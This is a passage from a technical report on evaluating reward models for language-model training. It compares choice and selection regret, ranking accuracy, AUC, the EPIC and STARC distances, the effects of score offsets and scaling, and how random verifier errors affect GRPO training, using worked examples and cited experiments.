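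The lost 40 per cent differs from the regret of 0.30 for the same policy because the two formulas use different reference points. Regret is measured on a scale from the worst policy to the best within the KL limit, whereas the NDR uses a scale from the initial policy to the one trained on the gold model. If training on the gold model barely improved the policy, the NDR's denominator is close to zero, and a small random change in either run can change the ratio a lot. The NDR also has no KL limit in reinforcement learning, where Wen and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so the two trained policies may have moved different distances from the initial policy. Best-of-*n* selection avoids this problem because its KL divergence is approximately log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* for any reward model.

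### Choice regret

*Choice regret* is the performance lost by training on the reward model that a metric picked instead of the one that would have trained best. Shang and colleagues express it as a percentage. They train the same language model with 13 reward models and record how much each run raises true quality. If *R*<sub>best</sub> is the largest increase and *R*<sub>chosen</sub> is the increase from the reward model with the best test result, the regret is

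$$100 \times \frac{R_{\mathrm{best}} - R_{\mathrm{chosen}}}{R_{\mathrm{best}}}$$

Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, a study of how to choose between checkpoints of a robot policy, divide by the range of results instead:

$$\frac{P_{\mathrm{best}} - P_{\mathrm{chosen}}}{P_{\mathrm{best}} - P_{\mathrm{worst}}}$$

where *P* is a checkpoint's success rate. Suppose three reward models would raise true quality by 0.20, 0.16 and 0.04, and the metric picks the second. The first formula gives a regret of 20 per cent and the second gives 0.25.

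The formulas can differ much more than this. If the three increases were 0.200, 0.196 and 0.192 and the metric selected the last, the percentage form would give 4 per cent and the normalised form 1, its maximum. The normalised form also depends on the weakest candidate. Adding a fourth reward model that lowers quality by 0.04 would reduce the regret in the first example from 0.25 to 0.17, although the metric still selects the same model. The percentage form is usually more useful to a team that cares about the final product, while the normalised form is better for comparing metrics across tasks of different difficulty.

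Neither version measures whether the candidates are any good, so a metric can have zero choice regret even when every reward model in the set is unfit for training. If training on true quality would have raised quality by 0.50, training on the chosen reward model falls 0.34 short. Of that gap, 0.04 is choice regret, which a better metric could have avoided. The other 0.30 is the policy regret of the best candidate, and only a better reward model could eliminate it.

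With more candidates, the metric is more likely to overrate at least one of them. The option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high, which decision theorists call the *optimizer's curse*. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in the preprint *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, measured the effect on two simulated movement tasks, with 45 policies per task, using a learned model of the environment to predict how well each policy would do. On the walking task, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 32 raised the normalised regret from 0.047 to 0.083. On the running task, where the predicted ranking was almost perfect, the regret fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001. The curse therefore seems to depend on how accurate the predictions are, although two tasks are not much evidence.

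### Estimating regret

Computing regret requires a numerical grade for each completion, so preference labels alone are not enough. If an answer key grades correct completions 1 and incorrect ones 0, selection regret is 1 when the reward model chooses an incorrect completion from a pool that contains a correct one, and 0 otherwise. On prompts with one correct and three incorrect completions, the format that RewardBench 2 mostly uses, average selection regret is one minus the accuracy.

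With other pools, the two can diverge. A pool with no correct completion always has a regret of 0, because it contains nothing better than the completion the reward model chose. A test set full of prompts that the policy never solves would therefore make any reward model look good.

The evaluator also has to grade every completion in each pool to find the best one. For 500 prompts with 16 completions each, that is 8,000 grades, while a rough estimate of ranking accuracy needs only one labelled pair per prompt. Errors in the grades also make regret look larger than it is. Suppose 16 completions are equally good, and each grade has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest grade will be about 0.18 too high on average. If the reward model's choice is unrelated to these errors, its regret will appear to be about 0.18 on average, when it is actually zero. Regrading the apparent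 winner and the chosen completion, and using only the new grades, removes this bias, though the apparent winner may not be the true best.

The estimate of regret is noisy even when every grade is correct. Each prompt contributes one chosen completion, and regret may be zero on most prompts, so the average depends on a small number of failures. If a reward model chooses wrongly on 10 per cent of 500 prompts with 1-or-0 grades, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. Another model that chooses wrongly on 12 per cent could easily be just as good. Testing both models on the same pools makes the comparison more precise, because prompts on which they choose the same completion add nothing to the difference between their scores.

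Average regret, like accuracy and AUC, can hide a serious failure. A mean regret of 0.02 over 500 prompts could come from a loss of 0.02 on every prompt, which few users would notice, or from a loss of 1 on ten prompts and none on the other 490. If all ten ask about drug doses, the reward model is unsafe for that subject even though its average regret is low. Evaluators should therefore report the mean, the regret for each type of prompt, and the share of prompts with a large loss.

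Choice regret is even harder to estimate because each observation requires training with every candidate. Shang and colleagues repeated every run three times, so they needed 39 runs for one language model to get a single choice regret for each metric. Kim and colleagues averaged over 80 training runs, each with 12 checkpoints, and tested every checkpoint 200 times. Even with that much averaging, choosing by validation loss on held-out demonstrations gave a normalised regret of 0.24, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.03 to 0.50. Their own metric gave 0.08, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.14, which lies entirely inside the interval for validation loss.

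### Why low test error does not guarantee low regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that a test set can only establish that a reward model is accurate on the distribution the test set was drawn from. Optimising a policy against the reward model changes that distribution. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. The initial policy writes 1,000 different completions of a prompt with equal probability. Half are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. The reward model scores every completion at its exact quality, except for one bad completion that it scores at 1.01.

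On data from the initial policy, the average error is 0.001 and the AUC is 0.998. But the policy that maximises the score always produces the overrated completion, so its policy regret is 1, the largest possible value.

A KL limit reduces the damage. With a limit of 0.7, the policy with the highest average score within the limit would write the bad completion only 1 per cent of the time. The share rises to 10 per cent with a limit of 1, 48 per cent with a limit of 3 and almost 100 per cent with a limit of 6.9. A reward model that is harmless under light optimisation can therefore be useless under heavy optimisation. These figures assume a perfect optimiser. Actual training might take a long time to find the bad completion, since it would appear only about once in 1,000 samples.

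A low test error does guarantee low regret under a further condition. Let ε be the average absolute error on the test data, and suppose that neither the policy that maximises true quality nor the one that maximises the score makes any completion more than *K* times as probable as it is in the test data. The average error on each policy's own completions is then at most *K*ε. The second policy has at least as high an average score as the first, so it can only be worse in true quality because of these errors, and

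$$J(\pi_q) - J(\pi_s) \le 2K\varepsilon$$

where π<sub>q</sub> maximises true quality and π<sub>s</sub> maximises the score. In the example, *K* is 1,000 and the bound is about 2, which is no help because the loss can never exceed 1. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 with the same *K*, the average error would have to be below 0.00005.

### Distances that bound policy regret

Some researchers have looked for a way to measure the difference between two reward functions that puts a direct upper bound on policy regret. Most of this work concerns agents that take a series of actions and receive a reward after each one. The *return* is the total of these rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step.

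Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC). Two reward functions can look different and still lead to the same best policy, for example if one is twice the other. They may also differ by *potential shaping*, which adds rewards for reaching certain states and subtracts them again on leaving. EPIC first removes the shaping from both functions. It then computes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of situations, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

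$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. For completions of one prompt, removing the shaping amounts to subtracting the average score. The scores and qualities of completions A to D have a correlation of 0.65, which gives a distance of 0.42. Unlike ranking accuracy, this distance depends on the gaps between scores.

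Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward, instead of the best policy for the true reward *R*, is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

Here ‖*R*‖<sub>2</sub> measures the overall size of the true reward, and *K* again limits how much more often a situation occurs under either policy than under the coverage distribution. The bound is loose. If every true reward is either +1 or −1, the largest possible loss of return is 2/(1 − γ). Even when *K* is 1, its minimum, a distance of 0.1 gives a bound of at least 1.6/(1 − γ), or 80 per cent of that largest loss.

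The coverage condition also matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues trained agents to navigate around a wall to a goal. One reward function, Mirage, matched the true reward except at one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward model learned from preferences, using coverage from three sources. Distances are multiplied by 1,000.

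| Reward function | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert routes | Distance, mixture of both | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

On expert routes, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward because experts never went near the spot. On random actions, it still looked better than the reward model learned from preferences. Only the mixture showed that it was wrong. The distance was much more reliable for ordinary learned rewards, where it followed policy regret closely at checkpoints throughout training.

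Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound is not relative to what an agent can actually gain or lose in a given environment. Their alternative, a family of distances called *STAndardised Reward Comparison* (STARC), also removes differences between reward functions that have no effect in that environment. If *d* is a STARC distance and the learned reward rates policy π<sub>2</sub> at least as highly as π<sub>1</sub>, then

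$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d$$

where *J* is the true return and *U* is a constant. The bound covers any change that the learned reward favours, so it also applies to a policy that training has only partly optimised. They prove a lower bound as well: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another positive constant times the same range times *d*. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case regret. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this obstacle because it takes the environment into account.

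In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The best STARC distance reached 0.87.

STARC would be difficult to use for approving a language model's reward model. The calculation requires the true reward, which the designer usually lacks. The constant *U* can also be large. For a single prompt, one STARC distance is the same as the correlation distance above. In the example with 1,000 completions, that distance is only 0.03 although the regret is total, so *U* must be at least 31. Estimates of the distance can also be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, on a scale where opposites are 2 apart. The estimates put the tested reward functions in the expected order,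 but a team could not have relied on a fixed threshold.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a STARC distance that ranges from 0 to 1 and states that unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the distance is Euclidean, the correct figure is 0.71, as with EPIC.

### A bound from a single pair

When choosing a policy from a fixed list, the regret depends on far fewer errors. Ariq and Ahmad prove that the regret of choosing the policy with the highest predicted return is no larger than the error on a single comparison, between that policy and the truly best one.

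The proof is short and works for completions too, if the scores are on the same scale as true quality. Call the best completion *b* and the chosen one *c*. Because *c* has the highest score, *s*<sub>b</sub> − *s*<sub>c</sub> is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the true difference can only leave the result unchanged or make it larger:

$$q_b - q_c \le (q_b - q_c) - (s_b - s_c)$$

When a reward model chooses between two completions, the regret is at most the error in the predicted difference between their qualities. For example, suppose the model predicts 0.8 for a completion with a quality of 0.6, and 0.7 for one with a quality of 0.9. It chooses the first, so the regret is 0.3. The second completion is better by 0.3, but the model predicts that it is worse by 0.1, so the bound is 0.4.

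Errors that affect both completions equally cancel out, so a large average error may cause no regret. The bound also applies to the choice between reward models. If a metric predicts how good a policy each reward model will produce, the choice regret is at most the metric's error in predicting the difference in policy quality between the chosen reward model and the best one.

Nobody knows in advance which option is best, so a guarantee must cover every option that might be the best. Ariq and Ahmad tried to establish such guarantees by testing policies in the real environment. After eight tests per policy, their method could certify the winner in 13.2 per cent of cases on the running task and in none on the walking task.

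## How the three measures can pick different checkpoints

If every checkpoint's errors are plain random noise, ranking accuracy, AUC and regret all put the checkpoints in the same order. So when the three measures give different best checkpoints on a large test set, the errors of at least some of those checkpoints must not be plain random noise.

### When the errors are plain noise

Suppose a completion's score is its true quality plus an error, *s* = *q* + *z*. Quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ<sub>q</sub> and σ<sub>z</sub>. The correlation between score and quality is then

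$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2}}$$

It is 1 when there are no errors and approaches 0 as the noise grows.

To find the ranking accuracy, take two completions of one prompt. The difference in their qualities and the difference in their scores also have correlation *r*. After scaling both differences to a standard deviation of 1, we can write them as

$$\Delta q = U, \qquad \Delta s = rU + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,V$$

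where *U* and *V* are independent standard normal variables. Plot (*U*, *V*) as a point in the plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. One line through the origin separates positive from negative values of Δ*q*, another does the same for Δ*s*, and the angle between the lines is arccos *r*. The reward model gets the pair wrong when the point lies in one of the two wedges where the signs differ. Together these wedges cover a share arccos(*r*)/π of all directions, so

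$$\mathrm{acc} = 1-\frac{\arccos r}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}, \qquad r = \sin\!\Big(\pi\big(\mathrm{acc}-\tfrac12\big)\Big)$$

An accuracy of 0.75 gives *r* = sin 45°, or 0.71. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives the equivalent formula for Kendall's tau, (2/π) arcsin *r*.

In best-of-*n* selection, a reward model achieves a fraction *r* of the possible gain in quality, whatever the value of *n*. Completions that score *k* standard deviations above the average are, on average, only *rk* standard deviations above it in quality, because part of a high score is luck. If the highest of *n* scores is on average *m*<sub>n</sub> standard deviations above the mean, the chosen completion gains an average of *r* *m*<sub>n</sub> σ<sub>q</sub> in true quality, while a perfect scorer would gain *m*<sub>n</sub> σ<sub>q</sub>. The selection regret is therefore (1 − *r*) *m*<sub>n</sub>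 σ<sub>q</sub>. With 16 completions, *m*<sub>n</sub> is 1.77, so a reward model with an accuracy of 0.75 (*r* ≈ 0.71) gains 1.25 standard deviations of quality, 0.52 less than a perfect scorer.

The same fraction applies to a policy trained under a KL penalty. Training shifts the policy towards higher scores but doesn't change how quality depends on the score, so at the same KL divergence the policy's quality improves *r* times as much as it would from training on true quality.

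AUC can also be calculated from *r*. If all prompts have the same distribution of quality and the better half of completions count as correct, AUC is 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(*r*/√2).

| Ranking accuracy | Correlation *r*, and share of the best-of-*n* gain kept | AUC | Selection regret, *n* = 16 (in σ<sub>q</sub>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 1.22 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
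| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

Under these assumptions, one number fixes all the others, and a team could use whichever is cheapest to measure.

Wen and colleagues use the same model of accuracy but solve it numerically, because they consider their integral too complex to solve analytically. They compare accuracy with the gain in true quality per unit of gain in score, which equals *r*². At an accuracy of 0.75 this ratio is 0.5, although the policy keeps 71 per cent of the possible improvement. The ratio is lower because the noise also inflates the score gain in the denominator.

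The paper's trained reward models did not all follow the theoretical curve, and pairs of gold and tested models with similar accuracy behaved differently. As best-of-*n* selection became stronger, true quality hardly fell with one gold model but fell noticeably with another for nearly every reward model tested. Plain noise can't cause such a decline, because *r* *m*<sub>n</sub> keeps rising with *n*.

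### Three checkpoints, each best on one measure

In this invented example with only two prompts, each of the three measures picks a different checkpoint. Checkpoints A, B and C score the same eight completions, and completions with a quality of at least 0.5 count as correct.

| Completion | True quality | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 1, second | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
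| Prompt 1, third | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 1, fourth | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 2, first | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Prompt 2, second | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 2, third | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2, fourth | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each prompt has six pairs of completions. A gets 11 of the 12 pairs right, misordering only the first two completions of prompt 2. B gets seven right and C six.

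Pooled AUC compares each of the three correct completions with each of the five incorrect ones, for 15 pairs. B ranks all 15 pairs correctly because its lowest score for a correct completion, 0.7, is above its highest score for an incorrect one, 0.5. A ranks 12 pairs correctly and C ranks 11.

Regret depends only on the completion with the highest score. C picks the best completion on both prompts. B picks the second-best completion on prompt 1 and loses 0.4 in quality. A picks the best completion on prompt 1, but on prompt 2 it picks one with a quality of 0.2 when one with a quality of 1.0 was available.

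| Measure | A | B | C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 0.917 | 0.583 | 0.500 | A |
| Pooled AUC | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 | B |
| Mean selection regret | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 | C |

If the errors were random noise, best-of-4 selection at these accuracies would keep 97 per cent of a perfect scorer's gain with A, 26 per cent with B and none with C. The actual shares are 35, 67 and 100 per cent, the opposite order. Eight completions are too few to choose a checkpoint from, and the measures could disagree on them by chance alone. But the same pattern could repeat over thousands of prompts.

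### Light and heavy optimisation

None of the three picks is simply right, because the best checkpoint depends on how hard the team optimises against its scores.

Consider the first step of policy-gradient training. Give each completion *i* of a prompt an adjustable number θ<sub>i</sub>, and let the policy write it with probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

This is a *softmax* policy. All the θ<sub>i</sub> start equal, so each of the four completions has a probability of 1/4. A small increase in θ<sub>i</sub> raises the average score at a rate of (*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)/4, where *s̄* is the mean score for the prompt. A gradient step of size η therefore changes θ<sub>i</sub> by η(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)/4. By the same reasoning, average true quality rises at a rate of (*q*<sub>i</sub> − *q̄*)/4, so the step improves true quality by about

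$$\frac{\eta}{16}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(q_i-\bar q)$$

Over the two prompts, the sum is 0.245 for A, 0.643 for B and 0.220 for C, so B gives by far the best first step. B has the widest gap between good and bad completions on prompt 1, and mixing up the best two does little harm while the policy is still raising the probability of both.

At the other extreme, a policy that fully maximises the score writes only the top-scored completion. Its average quality is 0.6 with A, 0.8 with B and 1.0 with C, so C is the best choice.

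Between these extremes, training with a KL penalty of strength β gives each completion a probability proportional to *e*<sup>s/β</sup>, because the initial policy here is uniform. A smaller β allows heavier optimisation. The table shows the average true quality for several values of β and for best-of-*n* selection from every possible set of *n* different completions.

| Use of the scores | A | B | C |
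|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Best of 2 | **0.59** | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Best of 3 | 0.65 | 0.73 | **0.75** |
| Best of 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | **1.00** |
| Training, β = 1 | 0.42 | **0.47** | 0.42 |
| Training, β = 0.1 | 0.59 | **0.77** | 0.75 |
| Training, β = 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.81 | **0.92** |

Checkpoint A, which has the highest ranking accuracy, is also the best at selecting from two completions. This makes sense because best-of-2 selection is a single pairwise comparison. But each wrong pair loses the difference in quality between its two completions, and these losses add up to 0.8 for A's one wrong pair, 1.0 for B's five and 1.6 for C's six. A's lead over B is therefore much smaller in best-of-2 selection than in ranking accuracy.

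Wen and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in real training. They measured accuracy on pairs taken from different parts of the gold model's ranking. For best-of-*n* selection, accuracy predicted the results best when the pairs compared middling completions with poor ones. For proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, it predicted them best when the pairs compared top completions with middling ones. They think this is because PPO optimises more aggressively, so the trained policy's completions rank higher and errors among good completions matter more.

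This suggests choosing a checkpoint with the measure closest to its intended use. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea outside reinforcement learning, on classifiers trained on 26 tabular data sets and two image collections. It compared the checkpoint each validation criterion selected with the one that performed best on the test set. No criterion was best in every case. When training ran for its full length, choosing by the final evaluation metric often did as well as choosing by a validation loss, or better. But it could do worse when the same metric also decided when to stop training.

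### Costly errors at the top

Ranking accuracy and selection regret can disagree almost completely, because regret depends only on which completion the reward model ranks first. Suppose one reward model orders *n* completions perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets *n* − 1 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 2/*n*. Suppose another puts the best completion first and the rest in reverse order. It gets only *n* − 1 pairs right, so its accuracy is 2/*n*. With 16 completions, the first model has an accuracy of 87.5 per cent but returns the worst completion, while the second has an accuracy of 12.5 per cent and no regret.

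Regret also depends on the size of the quality gap between completions, which ranking accuracy ignores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse reward models by their pairwise error, which is one minus ranking accuracy, with ties counted as half correct. They prove that when this error is small and *n* is well chosen, best-of-*n* selection achieves the best possible guarantee on the *win rate*, the probability that the chosen completion beats a random one from the initial policy. But a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in true quality.

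For example, suppose 1 per cent of completions have a quality of 1 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. A reward model that ranks the second-best 1 per cent above the best 1 per cent, and makes no other mistakes, misorders only 0.02 per cent of pairs. A completion from the second group beats a random completion 98.5 per cent of the time, against 99.5 per cent for the best group, so the win rate barely changes. But when choosing from 100 samples, a perfect scorer returns a completion of quality 1 in 63 per cent of cases and this reward model in only 23 per cent, so its average regret is about 0.36.

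This matters only if the numerical gaps are meaningful. Sriraman and Block argue that when people supply only comparisons, there may be no true numerical quality beyond the order, which makes the win rate the more natural target. That is reasonable for style or tone but a poor fit for medical advice, where the difference between a mediocre answer and a harmful one is real even if annotators recorded only which was better.

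### Score offsets between prompts

Adding the same offset to every score on one prompt can change pooled AUC, but it doesn't change ranking accuracy, selection regret or the policy update. If B's scores on prompt 2 were all higher by 1, its pooled AUC would fall from 1.00 to 0.60. B would drop from first place to last and A would have the highest pooled AUC, although B would still train the same policy.

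Offsets can also inflate a measure. The overall covariance between score and quality is the covariance of the prompt averages plus the average covariance within prompts, and best-of-*n* selection benefits only from the second part. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports this problem in a benchmark of 5,000 prompts. Prompt difficulty, topic or response length could be the cause, because each can move a judge's scores and the true quality together. The problem remained on mathematics questions with objectively correct answers, so subjective labels can't be the whole explanation.

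The offsets are useful for some tasks, such as selecting training data, where a team scores responses to many prompts and keeps the highest 30 per cent across all prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies this task using small reward models trained on HelpSteer, a data set with four responses per prompt, each rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Another also learned to match each prompt's average rating. The table shows the results for the larger of two model sizes, with 1.7 billion parameters.

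| Training target | Accuracy within prompts | Mean rating of the selected set |
|---|---|---|
| Differences within prompts only | 0.761 | baseline |
| Differences and prompt averages | 0.753 | 0.118 higher |

Someone choosing by ranking accuracy would pick the first reward model, which is slightly better at comparing responses to the same prompt, although the second is clearly better at filtering data. The rating difference was positive in all five pairs of matched training runs, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.072 to 0.160.

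In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed only the offsets of six existing reward models, by subtracting from each score the model's average score on separately generated responses to the same prompt. This kept every ranking within a prompt the same, but it replaced 23 to 50 per cent of the selected responses and lowered their average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The average scores evidently carried useful information about which prompts had good responses.

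### Graded quality and the correct–incorrect cut

AUC also depends on the quality threshold that separates correct from incorrect completions. With a threshold of 0.5, B can score the completion of quality 0.6 above the one of quality 1.0 without lowering its AUC, because both count as correct. The selection regret from this mistake is still 0.4.

Moving the cut can change which checkpoint wins. The table gives the average within-prompt AUC in the same example for three cuts.

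| Counts as correct | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of at least 0.15 | **1.00** | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Quality of at least 0.5 | 0.83 | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| Quality of at least 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.83 | **1.00** |

AUC with a low cut between bad and good grades measures how well a checkpoint recognises very poor completions, while AUC with a high cut measures how well it recognises the best ones. When the grades come from an answer key, the cut is usually part of the task. When they are ratings from 1 to 10, someone has to choose the cut, and a team that has already seen the scores could unintentionally choose one that favours its preferred checkpoint. Reporting AUC at several cuts would show how much the result depends on that choice.

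### The scale of the scores

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a positive number doesn't change its ranking accuracy, AUC or selection regret, but it can change training. Tripling C's scores would triple the gain from its first gradient step to 0.66, just above B's 0.643. With a KL penalty, multiplying the scores by 20 has the same effect as reducing β from 1 to 0.05, which changes the best checkpoint in the example from B to C.

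GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this effect. The first-step sums become 2.19 for A, 2.54 for B and 1.74 for C. B still leads, but its sum is now about 1.2 times A's, down from 2.6 times, so most of its original lead came from the spread of its scores.

Scale matters even for best-of-*n* selection when a team adds scores from two or more models. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) tested this in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* with a language model that designs engines. A successful design must be physically feasible and close to a required mass. A separate score estimates each property, and the selector picks the design with the highest sum. They multiplied the feasibility score by different constants and kept the designs and the mass scores fixed. This rescaling does not change the AUC of the feasibility score.

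| Feasibility score multiplied by | Successful best-of-16 choices |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4% |
| 0.1 | 31.2% |
| 1 | 18.5% |
| 10 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 16.0% |

About 64 per cent of the pools contained a successful design, so selection regret ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 while the AUC stayed the same. Training had already made 87 per cent of the designs feasible. Among these, differences in the feasibility score were mostly irrelevant to success, but they were large enough to outweigh the differences in mass. (A fixed scorer's AUC can also fall merely because the policy has improved, which is a separate problem.)

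Cieślak and Łubiński also work out how much of the choice AUC leaves open. If the feasibility score may be transformed in any way that preserves its order, a design can come first as long as no other design is at least as good on both scores and better on one. When the two scores are independent, a pool of *n* designs contains on average

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n$$

such designs. That is 3.4 for a pool of 16, and only one pool in 16 has a single possible winner. Real scores tend to be positively related, which reduces the ambiguity. In a second task, the selection of programs for processing heart recordings, the average was 2.3 designs for one language model and 2.2 for another. Testing the combined selector resolves most of it: a weight tuned on validation data came within 2 percentage points of the best weight on the test data.

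However, the best weight for selection produced worse policies in training than a higher weight. On validation data for the engine task, 23.8 per cent of best-of-16 choices succeeded with a weight of 0.005 on the feasibility score, compared with 13.4 per cent with a weight of 0.1. Cieślak and Łubiński then used each weighted sum to build pairs of preferred and rejected designs, and trained policies on them with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs without scoring new completions. With the same selector, the policies trained with the weight of 0.005 succeeded on 57 per cent of the test requirements, and those trained with the weight of 0.1 succeeded on 77 per cent. At the lower weight, the preferred designs were feasible only 13 percentage points more often than the rejected ones, compared with 48 points at the higher weight, so the pairs contained much less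 information about feasibility.

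## How scoring errors act during policy optimisation

Scoring errors affect a policy through the advantages, making completions that score too high more likely and those that score too low less likely. The damage depends on factors that ranking accuracy and AUC don't measure, such as how often the policy generates the completion and whether the same error recurs across prompts.

### Random errors in accept-or-reject rewards

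Suppose a verifier errs at random, accepting each correct completion with probability TPR and each incorrect one with probability FPR, whatever else the completion contains. Cai and colleagues show that the average reward is then *J* times the true reward (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect), plus FPR, where *J* is Youden's index, TPR − FPR.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO does with such rewards. If a share *p* of the policy's completions is correct, the verifier accepts a share *a* = FPR + *Jp*. Because the reward is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is

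$$\sigma = \sqrt{a(1-a)}$$

In a large group, the average advantages under GRPO are therefore

$$\text{correct: } \frac{\mathrm{TPR}-a}{\sigma} = \frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{incorrect: } \frac{\mathrm{FPR}-a}{\sigma} = -\frac{Jp}{\sigma}$$

and the gap between them is *J*/σ.

For example, if a quarter of the completions are correct, a perfect verifier gives advantages of 1.73 for correct completions and −0.58 for incorrect ones. A verifier that accepts 80 per cent of correct completions and 20 per cent of incorrect ones has a *J* of 0.6, and the average advantages shrink to 0.94 and −0.31. Each mistaken verdict still moves the policy in the wrong direction, but random mistakes fall on different completions each time, so over many steps they largely cancel and the policy follows the average advantages.

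To see where this leads, treat the policy as a choice between a correct and an incorrect answer, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−z</sup>). The average update to *z* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)*J*/σ, and a small change in *z* changes *p* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). With a learning rate η,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right-hand side except *J* is positive, so the share of correct completions rises towards 1 when *J* is positive, drifts at random when *J* is zero, and falls towards 0 when *J* is negative. Random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as *J* is positive.

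### The test on code generation

Rad and colleagues tested how scoring errors affect training, using Qwen2.5-3B and 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. Training ran for 1,410 steps with eight completions per problem and no KL penalty. They repeated each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems.

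The first four columns of the table give their settings and results. The last two are calculated from the starting accuracy of about 12.8 per cent, with the simplifying assumption that every problem had the same starting accuracy.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Final accuracy | Starting gap, *J*/σ | Starting gap in groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 2.99 | 2.26 |
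| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −0.20 | −0.19 |

The sign of *J* correctly predicted the direction of learning. The two verifiers with a *J* of 0.3 both have an AUC of 0.65, but the one that made only false negatives produced a policy that was 1.4 points better. That is about eight of the 594 problems, so it is weak evidence at best.

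The formula explains why the order could be real. Most of the policy's programs were wrong, so a false positive rate of 70 per cent meant that many of them were rewarded. These undeserved rewards raised σ and shrank the advantage gap. The formula implies that, for any given *J*, false positives do more harm than false negatives when fewer than half of the completions are correct, and less harm when more than half are.

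When groups are small, however, false negatives can leave many of them without an accepted program. The verifier with 70 per cent false negatives accepted only about 4 per cent of completions, so roughly 73 per cent of its groups of eight had none accepted and gave the policy no training signal. The last column accounts for this and ranks all six verifiers in the order of their final accuracy.

Rad and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the end of training. According to their equation, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*² when there are no false negatives, but only to 1/*t* when there are some. This would favour the verifier that makes only false positives, but they found the opposite. Also, none of the runs was near that stage, since accuracy was still below 21 per cent.

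The collapse at a *J* of −0.1 was much faster than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues think that the failing policy wrote longer and longer answers, and that their software gave zero reward to any answer over the length limit. This would have added false negatives and lowered *J* further.

### When random errors lower the final result

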